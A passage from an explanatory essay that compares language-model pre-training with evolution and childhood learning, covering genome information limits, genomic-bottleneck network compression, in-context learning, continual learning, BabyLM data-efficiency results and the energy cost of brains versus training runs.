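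| Llama 3's record of a 100,000-token prompt | 33 gigabytes |
| Weights of the same model | 140 gigabytes |
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 2 terabytes |
| Wiring of the human cortex | 260 terabytes |

These figures are capacities, and the amount of useful information may be much smaller. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with minimal loss. Biologists can detect selection on less than 15% of the human genome, which would be about 0.12 gigabytes, and much of that concerns other parts of the body, such as the liver and bones. But even if nine tenths of the trillion weights were useless and the entire genome were devoted to the brain, the remaining weights would still have over 250 times the genome's capacity.

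### How fast selection can fill a genome

Selection also adds information to a genome slowly. If each couple has four children and only the fitter two survive to breed, selection keeps the better half of the population, which is like getting the answer to one yes-or-no question, or one bit. Early theories, starting with the geneticist Motoo Kimura's in 1961, implied limits of this kind. If our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, and a generation lasts 25 years, one bit per generation adds up to 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, the size of a text file of about 5,000 words.

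The physicist David MacKay argued around 2000 that sex greatly raises the limit. In his model, a genome has many sites, each with a good or a bad version of a gene, and fitness is the number of good ones. If 10,000 sites are filled at random, a typical individual has 5,000 good versions, give or take 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 40 more than the whole. Without sex, the gain soon shrinks to at most about one bit per generation, because everyone comes to descend from the same few ancestors and the population has to wait for new mutations. With sex, the reshuffling of genes restores most of the variation, so the population can gain dozens of good versions in the next generation too. This gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of sites.

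Adding up the good versions of genes to estimate how fast a population can improve assumes that each version is equally useful whatever the rest of the genome contains. But genes often interact. A stronger jaw muscle, for example, may be no use without a skull that can anchor it. Where genes interact like this, the estimate is too high.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of what evolves away from what chance alone would produce. If selection fixes n bases at particular letters, it has stored 2n bits. It can also store a bit by spreading it thinly, making the good version slightly more likely at each of many sites. The information D that a population gains in one generation is limited by

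ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and the brackets denote its expected value. The early limits had no factor of N.

To see where N comes from, suppose a useful variant starts in one individual out of 100. By luck alone, it would take over the population one time in a hundred. Letting only that individual breed would make the variant's success certain. This stores 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Selection that only slightly improves the variant's chances stores less information but can yield up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Much of the cost of strong selection goes into making the variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result.

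With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03, the formula allows up to 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would fill a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and wasteful, and changing conditions can undo earlier adaptation. At 600 bits per generation, the human lineage could have gained at most 18 megabytes since it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

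Estimates range from 30 kilobytes to 18 megabytes, depending on the assumptions. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the human genome could contain at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but computer simulations did not support his mathematics.

Even the generous figure of 600 bits per generation is tiny compared with the information available in pre-training. A single update of GPT-3 used up to 3.2 million tokens. If each token carried just one bit of surprise, the update had over 5,000 times as much information available as selection gains in a generation. The network doesn't keep all of it, but it can clearly learn detail that selection would be too slow to build into a genome.

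### Passing a network through a small genome

A small genome can still encode a skill if it stores rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether rules this compact could also produce a network that performs a particular task.

Their experiments used two networks. The p-network (for phenotype) represents the brain, and the much smaller g-network represents the genome. Each unit in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, representing the chemical tags on the surface of a real neuron. Given the labels of two units, the g-network outputs the strength of the connection between them. Larger brains need only slightly longer labels, and 34 digits are enough to tell ten billion neurons apart.

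The researchers trained the p-network briefly on its task and then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. They rebuilt the p-network from the g-network's output, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits. They wanted a low value of

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀ is the rebuilt network's error before it learns anything, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

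| Task | Compression | Correct before learning (%) | Correct when fully trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 | 98 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79 | 98 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 92-fold | 76 | 89 |

A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either task. Shuffling the weights of the rebuilt digit network reduced its accuracy to that level, so the g-network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their general sizes. The method also worked for video games. After roughly 3,500-fold compression, a network with 3.3 million weights played *BeamRider* almost perfectly from the first game.

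The compressed photograph network inherited some skill, but to the researchers' surprise, it didn't learn any faster. It started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that score by training from random weights.

The results on new tasks were mixed. A network whose genome came from handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph genome was more useful. A network built from it and trained on pictures of house numbers learned as fast as one that had inherited the full set of photograph weights, though the genome held only 1/92 as many values. A network that inherited only the first layer took about 3.2 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy when that layer came from the genome, compared with 4.8 when it was copied directly. Inheriting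 only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers of an image network tend to detect simple features useful for many kinds of picture, while the last layers are more specialised.

Compression also changed what a simulated cheetah learned. Without it, the cheetah often found odd ways to move forward, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. With a modest 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, neither cheetah could cope at first, but the compressed one adapted much sooner. The uncompressed one's tricks didn't work in the stronger gravity.

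These networks are small and their tasks are narrow, and a human genome would have to achieve more than 300,000-fold compression. The procedure also differs from natural selection because what the p-network learns in one round passes directly into the next round's genome, as if a violinist's practice altered her children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that evolution can produce a similar result through the Baldwin effect. If animals that quickly learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, their descendants may eventually not need to learn it at all.

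### Knowledge, or a way of finding it

Patel objected that evolution passes on an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pre-training passes on the knowledge itself. He told Karpathy that a model's weights are literally its brain, whereas the sperm and egg contain no brain, so each person has to grow one.

Karpathy agreed that the genome involves "some miraculous compression", but replied that pre-training builds learning circuits as well as storing facts. He suspects the stored facts are one reason models do poorly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

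Patel's contrast is too sharp as a description of evolution. A genome can pass on particular skills, as burrowing mice show, and the compressed networks could read digits before any learning. Babies are born without facts partly because selection is too slow to put them in the genome. A fact such as who is king may be out of date before it has spread through the population, while a good way of learning stays useful for much longer. Lack of space can't be the whole reason, since the genome's 0.78 gigabytes could hold the plain text of more than a thousand novels.

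Karpathy's view of pre-training is better supported. It leaves a language model knowing chemistry, French and the plots of films, but nothing in the process forces the model to put general skills first. The genomic bottleneck partly does that for animals. The cheetah experiment and the early layers of the image network fit his hunch that a tighter bottleneck would leave a more adaptable learner, but the digit network is a counterexample. Making an inheritance smaller doesn't ensure that what remains is an ability to learn.

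### How a network learns from its prompt

If pre-training does build learning circuits, we should see them at work during in-context learning. Patel assumed that in-context learning is a different process from the gradient descent that produced it, just as human learning differs from evolution. Karpathy wasn't so sure. He recalled that researchers had found signs of gradient descent inside trained networks, and had also set a network's weights by hand so that it would perform gradient descent on its prompt.

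A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), followed by a 4, and the network has to supply the missing number. The rule is y = wx, with w equal to 2, but the network has to work that out. Ordinary gradient descent would start with w at 0 and reduce half the sum of the squared errors. Its first step gives

w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

so the prediction for a new x is

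η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is almost exactly what attention computes. Attention, the operation by which a transformer uses earlier tokens, compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up what the earlier ones contain, weighted by how well they match. Here the match is xᵢ · x and the content is yᵢ. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.4, which gives a prediction of 5.6. If the next two layers each perform another step, the predictions become 7.28 and then 7.78, approaching the right answer of 8. The network's weights stay the same throughout, and the improving value of w exists only in the activity of the network's units as they process this prompt.

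A large language model may not learn from its prompts in this way. The match is exact only for a simplified form of attention, and the studies Karpathy had in mind trained networks only to fit lines. Models can also handle many prompts by simpler means, such as finding the last occurrence of a word and repeating what came after it. Karpathy himself said that nobody really knows how in-context learning works.

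### Why storage is not learning

Patel then asked why learning from a prompt seems so much more intelligent than pre-training if both involve something like gradient descent. He suggested that the reason might be how much the model stores per token. Llama 3's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. During a prompt, each of the model's 80 layers stores 2,048 two-byte numbers for every token, a total of 320 kilobytes per token.

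But bits of storage per token are a poor measure of learning. If Meta had trained the same model on only 100 tokens, the model would have had about 11 billion bits of weights per token and learned almost nothing. The figure for pre-training is low because the model was trained on so much text. It can't memorise more than a small part of that text, so it has to find patterns that hold across many documents, which is much of what we mean by learning.

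The figure for the prompt, by contrast, overstates how much the model learns. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying each one takes only 17 bits. The model calculates the other 2.6 million bits stored for each token from the prompt and its own weights, and could calculate them again if they were deleted. They are more like a reader's working notes than new information. The size of the record also depends on engineering choices, such as having groups of eight attention heads share the same stored numbers, as this model does. Without the sharing, the record would be eight times as large, but nobody would expect the model to learn eight times as much.

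Patel's figures are a better guide to how accessible information is than to whether it has been learned. A model can quote its prompt accurately without having learned anything from it, just as a person can read aloud from an open page.

### Can a conversation be a lifetime?

In-context learning leaves a model's weights unchanged, just as an animal's learning leaves its genes unchanged. In this respect, in-context learning fits the role that the evolution view gives it, and Buckman's mapping of weights to genes and conversations to experience is accurate.

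However, a language model inherits far more information than it learns afterwards, while for humans it is close to the reverse. A person inherits less than a gigabyte of genetic information and ends up with a brain whose wiring would take hundreds of terabytes to describe. Llama 3 starts a conversation with 140 gigabytes of weights. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, adds at most 0.2 megabytes of new information, which is less than 1/600,000 of the size of the weights.

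The learning also doesn't last. In the line-fitting example, the network finds a good value of w but loses it when the prompt ends. If it is given the same pairs the next day, it has to start again from 0. A model therefore doesn't get better at a kind of problem by working on it in many conversations.

Engineers could make the comparison closer by letting a model keep what it learns. They call this problem continual learning, and many researchers are working on it.

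### Continual learning in 2026

In its classical form, a network learns a series of tasks and no longer has access to the data from earlier ones. After task k, the aim is to keep the total loss on all the tasks so far,

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ

as low as possible. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, since training only on the newest task reduces the last term and may raise all the others. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe several remedies. A developer can mix in some old examples, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or reserve separate parts of the network for separate tasks.

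The same survey reports progress on extending pre-training. In one study, models with 405 million and 10 billion weights absorbed new bodies of text with almost no loss on the old ones when researchers raised the learning rate again at the start and mixed in a small amount of the original data. Fine-tuning has been more difficult. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more, and training on a series of new tasks can also weaken a model's safety training. One group found that part of what looked like forgetting was a failure to apply knowledge the model still had, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere.

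*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a review of research from 2020 to early 2026, examines whether new knowledge conflicts with a model's existing knowledge, stays isolated from it or merges with it. Isolation protects what the model already knows, but a person who learns Italian after Spanish benefits from letting the two mix, despite some confusion.

Much of the newer work does not change the weights. Hou and colleagues describe a shift towards storing what a system learns outside the network, in memories that last between sessions, libraries of skills the system has written for itself, and rules it revises after feedback. An agent that works out how to use a company's accounting software can save the procedure and look it up the next time. This solves part of the persistence problem, but the model still has to learn from its notes in context each time. Byrnes's doubt that notes can replace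 organised knowledge also still applies.

Test-time training comes closer to what brains do, because it lets a model update some of its weights, or another writable store, while it is in use. If such methods become reliable enough for ordinary use, the case for the lifetime view will be much stronger, because the same kind of weight change will continue from pre-training into use, with no fixed point at which inheritance ends. Hou and colleagues mention a Bayesian view of continual learning that fits this picture, in which what a learner believes after one task is its prior for the next. The prior is then everything the learner has acquired so far, whichever process supplied it.

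The comparison would also depend on what happens to the updated weights. If each user's copy keeps its own changes until the developer discards it, the copies resemble individuals who inherit the same genes, learn different things and die. If the developer merges the copies' changes into the next version, that version will inherit what they learned. Animals can't pass on learning through their genes, though people do something similar by writing books.

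## Data: what a child hears and what a model reads

Children learn to talk from so few words that they must also be relying on something else. They may have an evolved prior, which the view that training resembles evolution requires. Eyesight, conversation and a better way of learning than a model's may also help.

### Counting the words

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) had children aged two months to four years, from 329 American families, wear small recorders, and used software to count the words adults said near them. The average was about 12,300 words in a twelve-hour day, or 4.5 million a year. At that rate a child hears about 22 million words by age five and 58 million by thirteen. Other estimates are higher. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by five, when children already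 process sentences much as adults do. Researchers often use 100 million as a round figure for a thirteen-year-old, which is more than most children hear by that age.

Many developers keep the size of their training data secret, but some disclose it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. The table counts each token as three quarters of a word.

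| Model | Words of training text | Multiple of a child's 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

If we use Gilkerson's average for a five-year-old instead, Qwen3's multiple is about 1.2 million. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated in 2023 that models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children, and the newest of these models exceeds that range. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude. That was right for GPT-3, but the figures the paper quotes for Llama 3 and a thirteen-year-old differ by more than five orders of magnitude.

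Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro calculate that reading GPT-3's training text would take 2,855 years without stopping to sleep. A person reading silently at 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,400 years. Llama 3's training text is fifty times as long, so by the linguists' method it would take about 143,000 years to read.

The two linguists think such numbers come close to an evolutionary timescale. Their case looks even better at the rate children hear speech. At 4.5 million words a year, GPT-3's text would last 50,000 years and Llama 3's 2.5 million. An unbroken line of people listening since our species appeared, about 300,000 years ago, would have heard only an eighth as many words as Llama 3 read. But our ancestors didn't pass on the words they heard. Selection could add at most a few hundred bits to their genes per generation. A network and a lineage can therefore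 be exposed to similar amounts of language and retain very different things from it.

### What a child sees

Words are only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has received far more data than any language model. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each carries ten bytes a second, the child receives about 10¹⁵ bytes in 16,000 waking hours, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model. In later talks LeCun reduced his estimate to one byte a second per fibre and compared the total with the training text of a larger model, which made the two amounts about equal.

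Gwern Branwen, who considers most of what a child sees redundant, says in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that attempts to measure the information in an image usually find it equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child saw a thousand tokens' worth of new information every second, four years would bring 58 billion tokens, less than 1/250 of Llama 3's training data. If the child saw one new scene a minute, at a thousand tokens each, the total would be only about a billion.

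Branwen also points out that models trained on pictures as well as text don't learn much faster from additional data than models trained on text alone. Giving a model a robot's body hasn't helped it with other tasks either. But robots have improved when engineers built their controllers on top of language models.

Blind children provide a more direct test of whether sight explains the gap in language. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that a young blind girl used "look" and "see" sensibly. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their heads. Blind toddlers do start more slowly, and Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) found that their vocabularies were about half a year behind on average. That delay suggests that sight helps with early words, but not that it can substitute for trillions of tokens. A deaf child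 whose family doesn't sign may get very little language, while a blind child hears as much as anyone, so Branwen combines two different cases when he remarks that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks.

A network can still learn a good deal about what words mean from sight. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used video from a camera that one boy wore on his head for a few hours a week between the ages of six and twenty-five months. They extracted 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances from the 61 hours with transcribed speech, about 1% of his waking time. They trained a network to give a frame and an utterance similar internal codes if they occurred together and different codes if they didn't.

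The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames, and it chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A system trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored about 67%. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that the words no longer matched the pictures, the score fell almost to chance.

Because the network started with no knowledge of objects, its success fits the lifetime view. It shows that ordinary learning procedures can connect words to things using a small part of one child's experience. But the main test covered only 22 words, and its frames came from the same boy's recordings. With photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy dropped to about 35%. The network also received speech as written text, already divided into words, whereas a baby has to pick words out of a stream of sound. It didn't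 learn to make sentences.

### Training on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much of a language a network can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants can use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply a collection of transcribed talk with children, stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles, though entrants may assemble their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a competition covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

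The first two rounds of the BabyLM Challenge let entrants repeat their data as often as they liked. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that they introduced a limit because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times, and because repetition favoured teams with more computing power. Models can now train on at most a billion words, counting repeats, or 100 million in the harder version. That still allows ten passes through the data, whereas children hear most sentences only once, though they may replay memories.

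The best-known test, BLiMP, presents pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and checks whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best results so far are 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Both came from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in blanks.

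GPT-BERT had some help that children don't get. Its developers could repeat the data without limit, and a third of their text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a large language model. Scores have been lower under the newer limit on repetition. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English score of 80.75% on the 2026 leaderboard as of early May.

These models are also best at grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares a standard GPT-2, trained on 100 million words, with a model that fills in blanks and learns to split words into pieces as it trains.

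| Correct answers (%) | Chance | GPT-2 | Model that learns to split words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Tracking what is in each box | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |

The 10-million-word models are similar. The entry that led that leaderboard in September 2026 came from an AI system that planned and ran the research itself, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Among the top entries, scores for everyday physical actions were still close to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest one reason, using the example of a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box. A model can do well on most text by learning that keys go with drawers, so training does little to make it track where this key went. Their system therefore hid more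 of the nearby clues during training. This helped, but the overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25.

Models trained on far more text have a larger advantage on tests of understanding than on BLiMP. In the 2025 round, Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP but fell well short of it on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. This fits Piantadosi's suspicion that most of a model's training text goes towards learning about meaning and the world. If so, the gap in data makes networks look worse at learning grammar than they are, since a child learns about the world from much more than words.

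His prediction that networks will learn language itself from as much data as a child gets looks less secure. Bazin and colleagues point out that BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, while the argument for inborn grammar concerns rare ones. On a newer test of rare constructions, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It barely beat chance at forming questions, the skill that Piantadosi tested with his sentence about the accordion, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children can do this by about age five. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from small models haven't refuted the case for inborn grammar, but they don't think the failures prove it either, because a different network might succeed.

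### Which differences matter

The competition also lets researchers add features of childhood one at a time to see which of them help. Many entrants have given their models simple sentences first and harder ones later, as children's experience does, without consistent gains. Talk addressed to children doesn't seem to help reliably either. Bazin and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it had trained on 4.3 million words of recorded family talk or on the same amount of Wikipedia. (Some children do without much of it, too. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.)

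Adding pictures to the training data has been just as disappointing. The organisers released a new collection of images and text for the 2024 round, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), but no entry beat the baseline models they supplied. In 2025 only one team tried, and it scored lower than those models.

In the same year the organisers let small models learn from a larger one. The winning team had its model continue a story, and a version of Llama graded the result for readability, coherence and creativity. The team's model scored 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly above the 54.1 of a model that learned from Llama's corrections, but the best model trained only on text scored 63.0. This is weak evidence that interaction doesn't explain the gap, because grading a story is quite different from answering a child's question about a dog in the room.

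Most of the successful changes have been to the network's design or its training task, such as filling in blanks instead of predicting the next word. Both are part of the network's prior, but engineers supply them. So far these changes have raised scores by several percentage points, but the resulting models are still far from matching a five-year-old.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that the small models couldn't learn reliably from examples in a prompt. They cite research suggesting that the necessary circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, whereas 100 million words come to about 130 million tokens. This is some of the competition's best evidence for the evolution view. If a network needs billions of tokens before it can learn quickly, then part of its training data goes towards building an ability to learn that a child has much earlier.

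### Giving a network a prior

If children learn quickly because evolution gave them a good prior, a network with a good prior should also learn language from less text. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tested this in 2025 using meta-learning, in which an outer loop searches for starting weights that make the inner loop learn fast. In its simplest form, the network starts with weights θ₀ and takes one step of ordinary learning on each task k:

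θₖ = θ₀ − α∇Lₖ(θ₀)

The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss that remains *after* learning:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β∇Σₖ Lₖ(θₖ)

Here α and β are the learning rates of the two loops, and the second gradient measures the effect of changing θ₀. Suppose a network has one weight and might be trained on either of two languages, with losses (θ−2)² and (θ−4)². With α at 0.25, each step halves the distance to the best weight for that language. After one step, a network that starts at 0 has a loss of 1 on the first language or 4 on the second, while one that starts at 3 has a loss of 0.25 on either. The outer loop therefore moves the starting weight towards 3, which is not the best weight for either language but is a good starting point for learning both.

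McCoy and Griffiths prepared a neural network using thousands of tiny artificial languages, whose sentences were strings of symbols that followed simple rules such as repetition or nesting. The network could then learn a new artificial language from a few examples, about as well as a much slower program that explicitly compared possible rules. They next trained it on fewer than ten million words of English that adults had spoken to children. It did slightly better than an otherwise identical network that started with random weights, and it also handled some sentences with repeated nesting better.

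This experiment mirrors the evolution view and shows that a prior formed from experience without any English can still help with English. But the researchers chose the artificial languages, so we can't tell whether evolution would have found a similar prior. The improvement was also small compared with the gap between networks and children.

Other researchers have tried the simpler method of training a network on artificial data before giving it any text. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one later, much as "if" leads a reader to expect "then". A model with a billion weights that began this way needed a third fewer tokens overall to predict text as well as one trained only on text. Parts of the network that formed while it trained on brackets remained important when it processed English.

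Liangze Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on a wider range of artificial data, which made up as little as 0.1% of the total. The models then reached the same loss on web text with 55% of the usual amount of text. In smaller tests, training on brackets raised a network's accuracy at finding an item in a long context from 10% to 98%. A little artificial data may therefore build some of the circuits that a network uses to learn from a prompt, without billions of words of human text. The later training on text then looks more like a child's learning.

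Cutting the data needed by a third or a half is useful to a developer, but the gap between child and model is a factor of 100,000 or more. If a prior explains most of that gap, children must start with something far richer than familiarity with brackets. They may well, since these experiments have tried only a few crude priors, and a newborn's brain has structure that no network has. The results show that a prior helps, but they don't establish that one could explain most of the gap.

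### Skills too new to have evolved

Sutskever doubts that an evolved prior is the main reason people need so much less data than models. When Patel asked him about this difference, he accepted that evolution has probably helped us a lot with seeing, hearing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks his own eyesight was already good enough for driving when he was five. He allowed that this visual ability might be inherited too, because a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

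Sutskever's argument rests on language, mathematics and programming, especially the last two. If our ancestors needed a skill for millions of years, a complicated inherited prior could explain why we learn it well. Our ancestors didn't write programs, yet people learn to program reliably from little data. He concludes that people might "have just better machine learning, period". Patel points out that models already beat the average person at all three skills, and Sutskever replies that the average person is still better at *learning* them.

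The amounts of data support him. An hour of mathematics every school day for twelve years adds up to about 2,200 hours. Even nonstop talking for all of those hours would come to only about 20 million words, far less than the mathematics in a large model's training text.

One reply is that new skills reuse old faculties, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "neuronal recycling". Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet learning to read changes roughly the same patch of cortex in almost everyone, within a region that also recognises objects and faces. Mathematics also builds on an older ability, since six-month-old babies can tell eight dots from sixteen. When Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of people reading computer code, they found activity mainly in a network that also handles logic puzzles and other demanding tasks.

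People have also adapted these skills to suit themselves. They kept the notations and programming languages they could learn and dropped many they couldn't, which is partly why the surviving ones suit human brains. And many pupils find mathematics hard, which we wouldn't expect if people were excellent at learning everything.

These replies weaken the inference from "recently invented" to "not due to evolution", but they don't restore the idea of a large stock of inherited knowledge. People born with a sense of rough quantity still have to learn algebra, and they do so from very few examples. If the inherited faculty is general enough to handle logic puzzles, algebra and programming, it is hard to distinguish from the better learning method Sutskever has in mind, which evolution would also have produced. His argument therefore counts against inherited knowledge of particular subjects, but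 not against an inherited ability to learn. Karpathy thinks pre-training builds such an ability alongside its store of facts.

Learners also bring what they have learned earlier in their lives. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, which most finished within a couple of minutes. When the researchers redrew the objects as meaningless patterns and changed how things moved, so that players could rely less on prior knowledge, people took more than twenty minutes. The expectation that things fall may be partly inborn, but everyone has to learn that keys open doors. A teenager's ten hours of driving lessons likewise come after about sixteen years of watching the world, often as a passenger in a car.

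### A bigger brain

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects both a rich inherited prior and a superior learning rule. Branwen points out that a human baby takes over 5,000 hours just to start crawling, and he thinks the search for many specialised inborn modules in the mind has failed. The second claim is too sweeping if it includes the reflexes and drives that Byrnes assigns to the brainstem and hypothalamus. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but none does clearly better than backpropagation. Human brains also look much like those of other primates, only larger.

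Branwen's own explanation starts with size. The brain has more than 500 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has weights, and larger networks generally learn more from each piece of data. He thinks today's models settle too early on memorising their text, which lowers the loss without teaching them the underlying rule. People memorise poorly and forget most of what they read, but they generalise better. He proposes training enormous networks, with ten trillion weights or more, on about 100 million words of varied text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall to push the network out of solutions based on memorisation until it found one that generalised.

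The proposal is speculative, and he knew of almost no research on networks that large. Some evidence supports it at a smaller scale. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, discouraged memorisation much more strongly than usual, and combined the predictions of several large networks. They estimated that ordinary training would need about five times as much data to do as well. But Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores among the 2025 BabyLM entries trained on text alone, though the entries also differed in many other ways.

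A fivefold reduction in data is larger than the reduction from training on artificial data first, but it still leaves most of the gap between models and children. If much bigger networks continued to close that gap, evolution's main contribution to human learning might be a very large brain and the means to feed it, which take far less genetic information to specify than a grammar does.

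## Energy and computation: brains, training runs and evolution

On 20 February 2026, in New Delhi, Anant Goenka of The Indian Express asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about AI's energy use. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman complained about people comparing the energy it takes to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a single question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said. He added that a person needs about twenty years of life and food, and that producing that person also took the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Altman therefore counted both a person's food, which belongs to the lifetime view, and their ancestors, who belong to the evolution view.

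Social media users called the remark "dystopian", according to Gizmodo. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports. Matteo Wong objects at greater length in his Atlantic article *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). He argues that growing up involves struggle, possible failure and wandering about in search of beauty, and that nobody "trains" a human. He also thinks the real problem with data centres is their effect on the climate, and that our ancestors' evolution is irrelevant to it. Both points may be right even if Altman's sums are correct. Wong also objects to the sums, saying that a brain uses much less energy than even an efficient model does on a simple question.

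### A childhood in megawatt-hours

An adult's brain uses about 20 watts and the whole body about 100. Over twenty years, or 175,000 hours, that comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours for the brain and 17.5 for the body. The brain's total would power an average American home for about four months.

A child's brain takes a larger share of the body's energy than an adult's does. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain takes up at each age. They found that its share peaks at around five, when the brain takes about 66% of the energy the body uses at rest and 43% of all the energy a child needs in a day. A five-year-old uses about 65 watts, so the brain gets about 28, more than an adult's does. Children also grow most slowly when their brains need the most energy, which suggests that the body delays growth to supply the brain. Whether we count the brain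 or the whole body matters less for a five-year-old, whose body uses about twice as much energy as the brain, than for an adult, whose body uses about five times as much.

In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Newer models take far more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates 310,000 megawatt-hours for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch's researchers started from 246 million hours of work by chips that can each draw 700 watts. They doubled the result to cover other hardware, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and then subtracted a quarter because chips rarely run at full power. The number of chip-hours is based largely on xAI's vague public statements, so the true total could be quite different.

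People also use energy besides the food they eat. Epoch AI's figures for the United States come to 81 megawatt-hours per person per year, or 1,620 over twenty years, including heating, transport and industry.

| Energy counted for one person over 20 years | Megawatt-hours | People who match GPT-3 | People who match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 3.5 | 370 | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 17.5 | 73 | 18,000 |
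| An American's share of national energy use | 1,620 | 0.8 | 190 |

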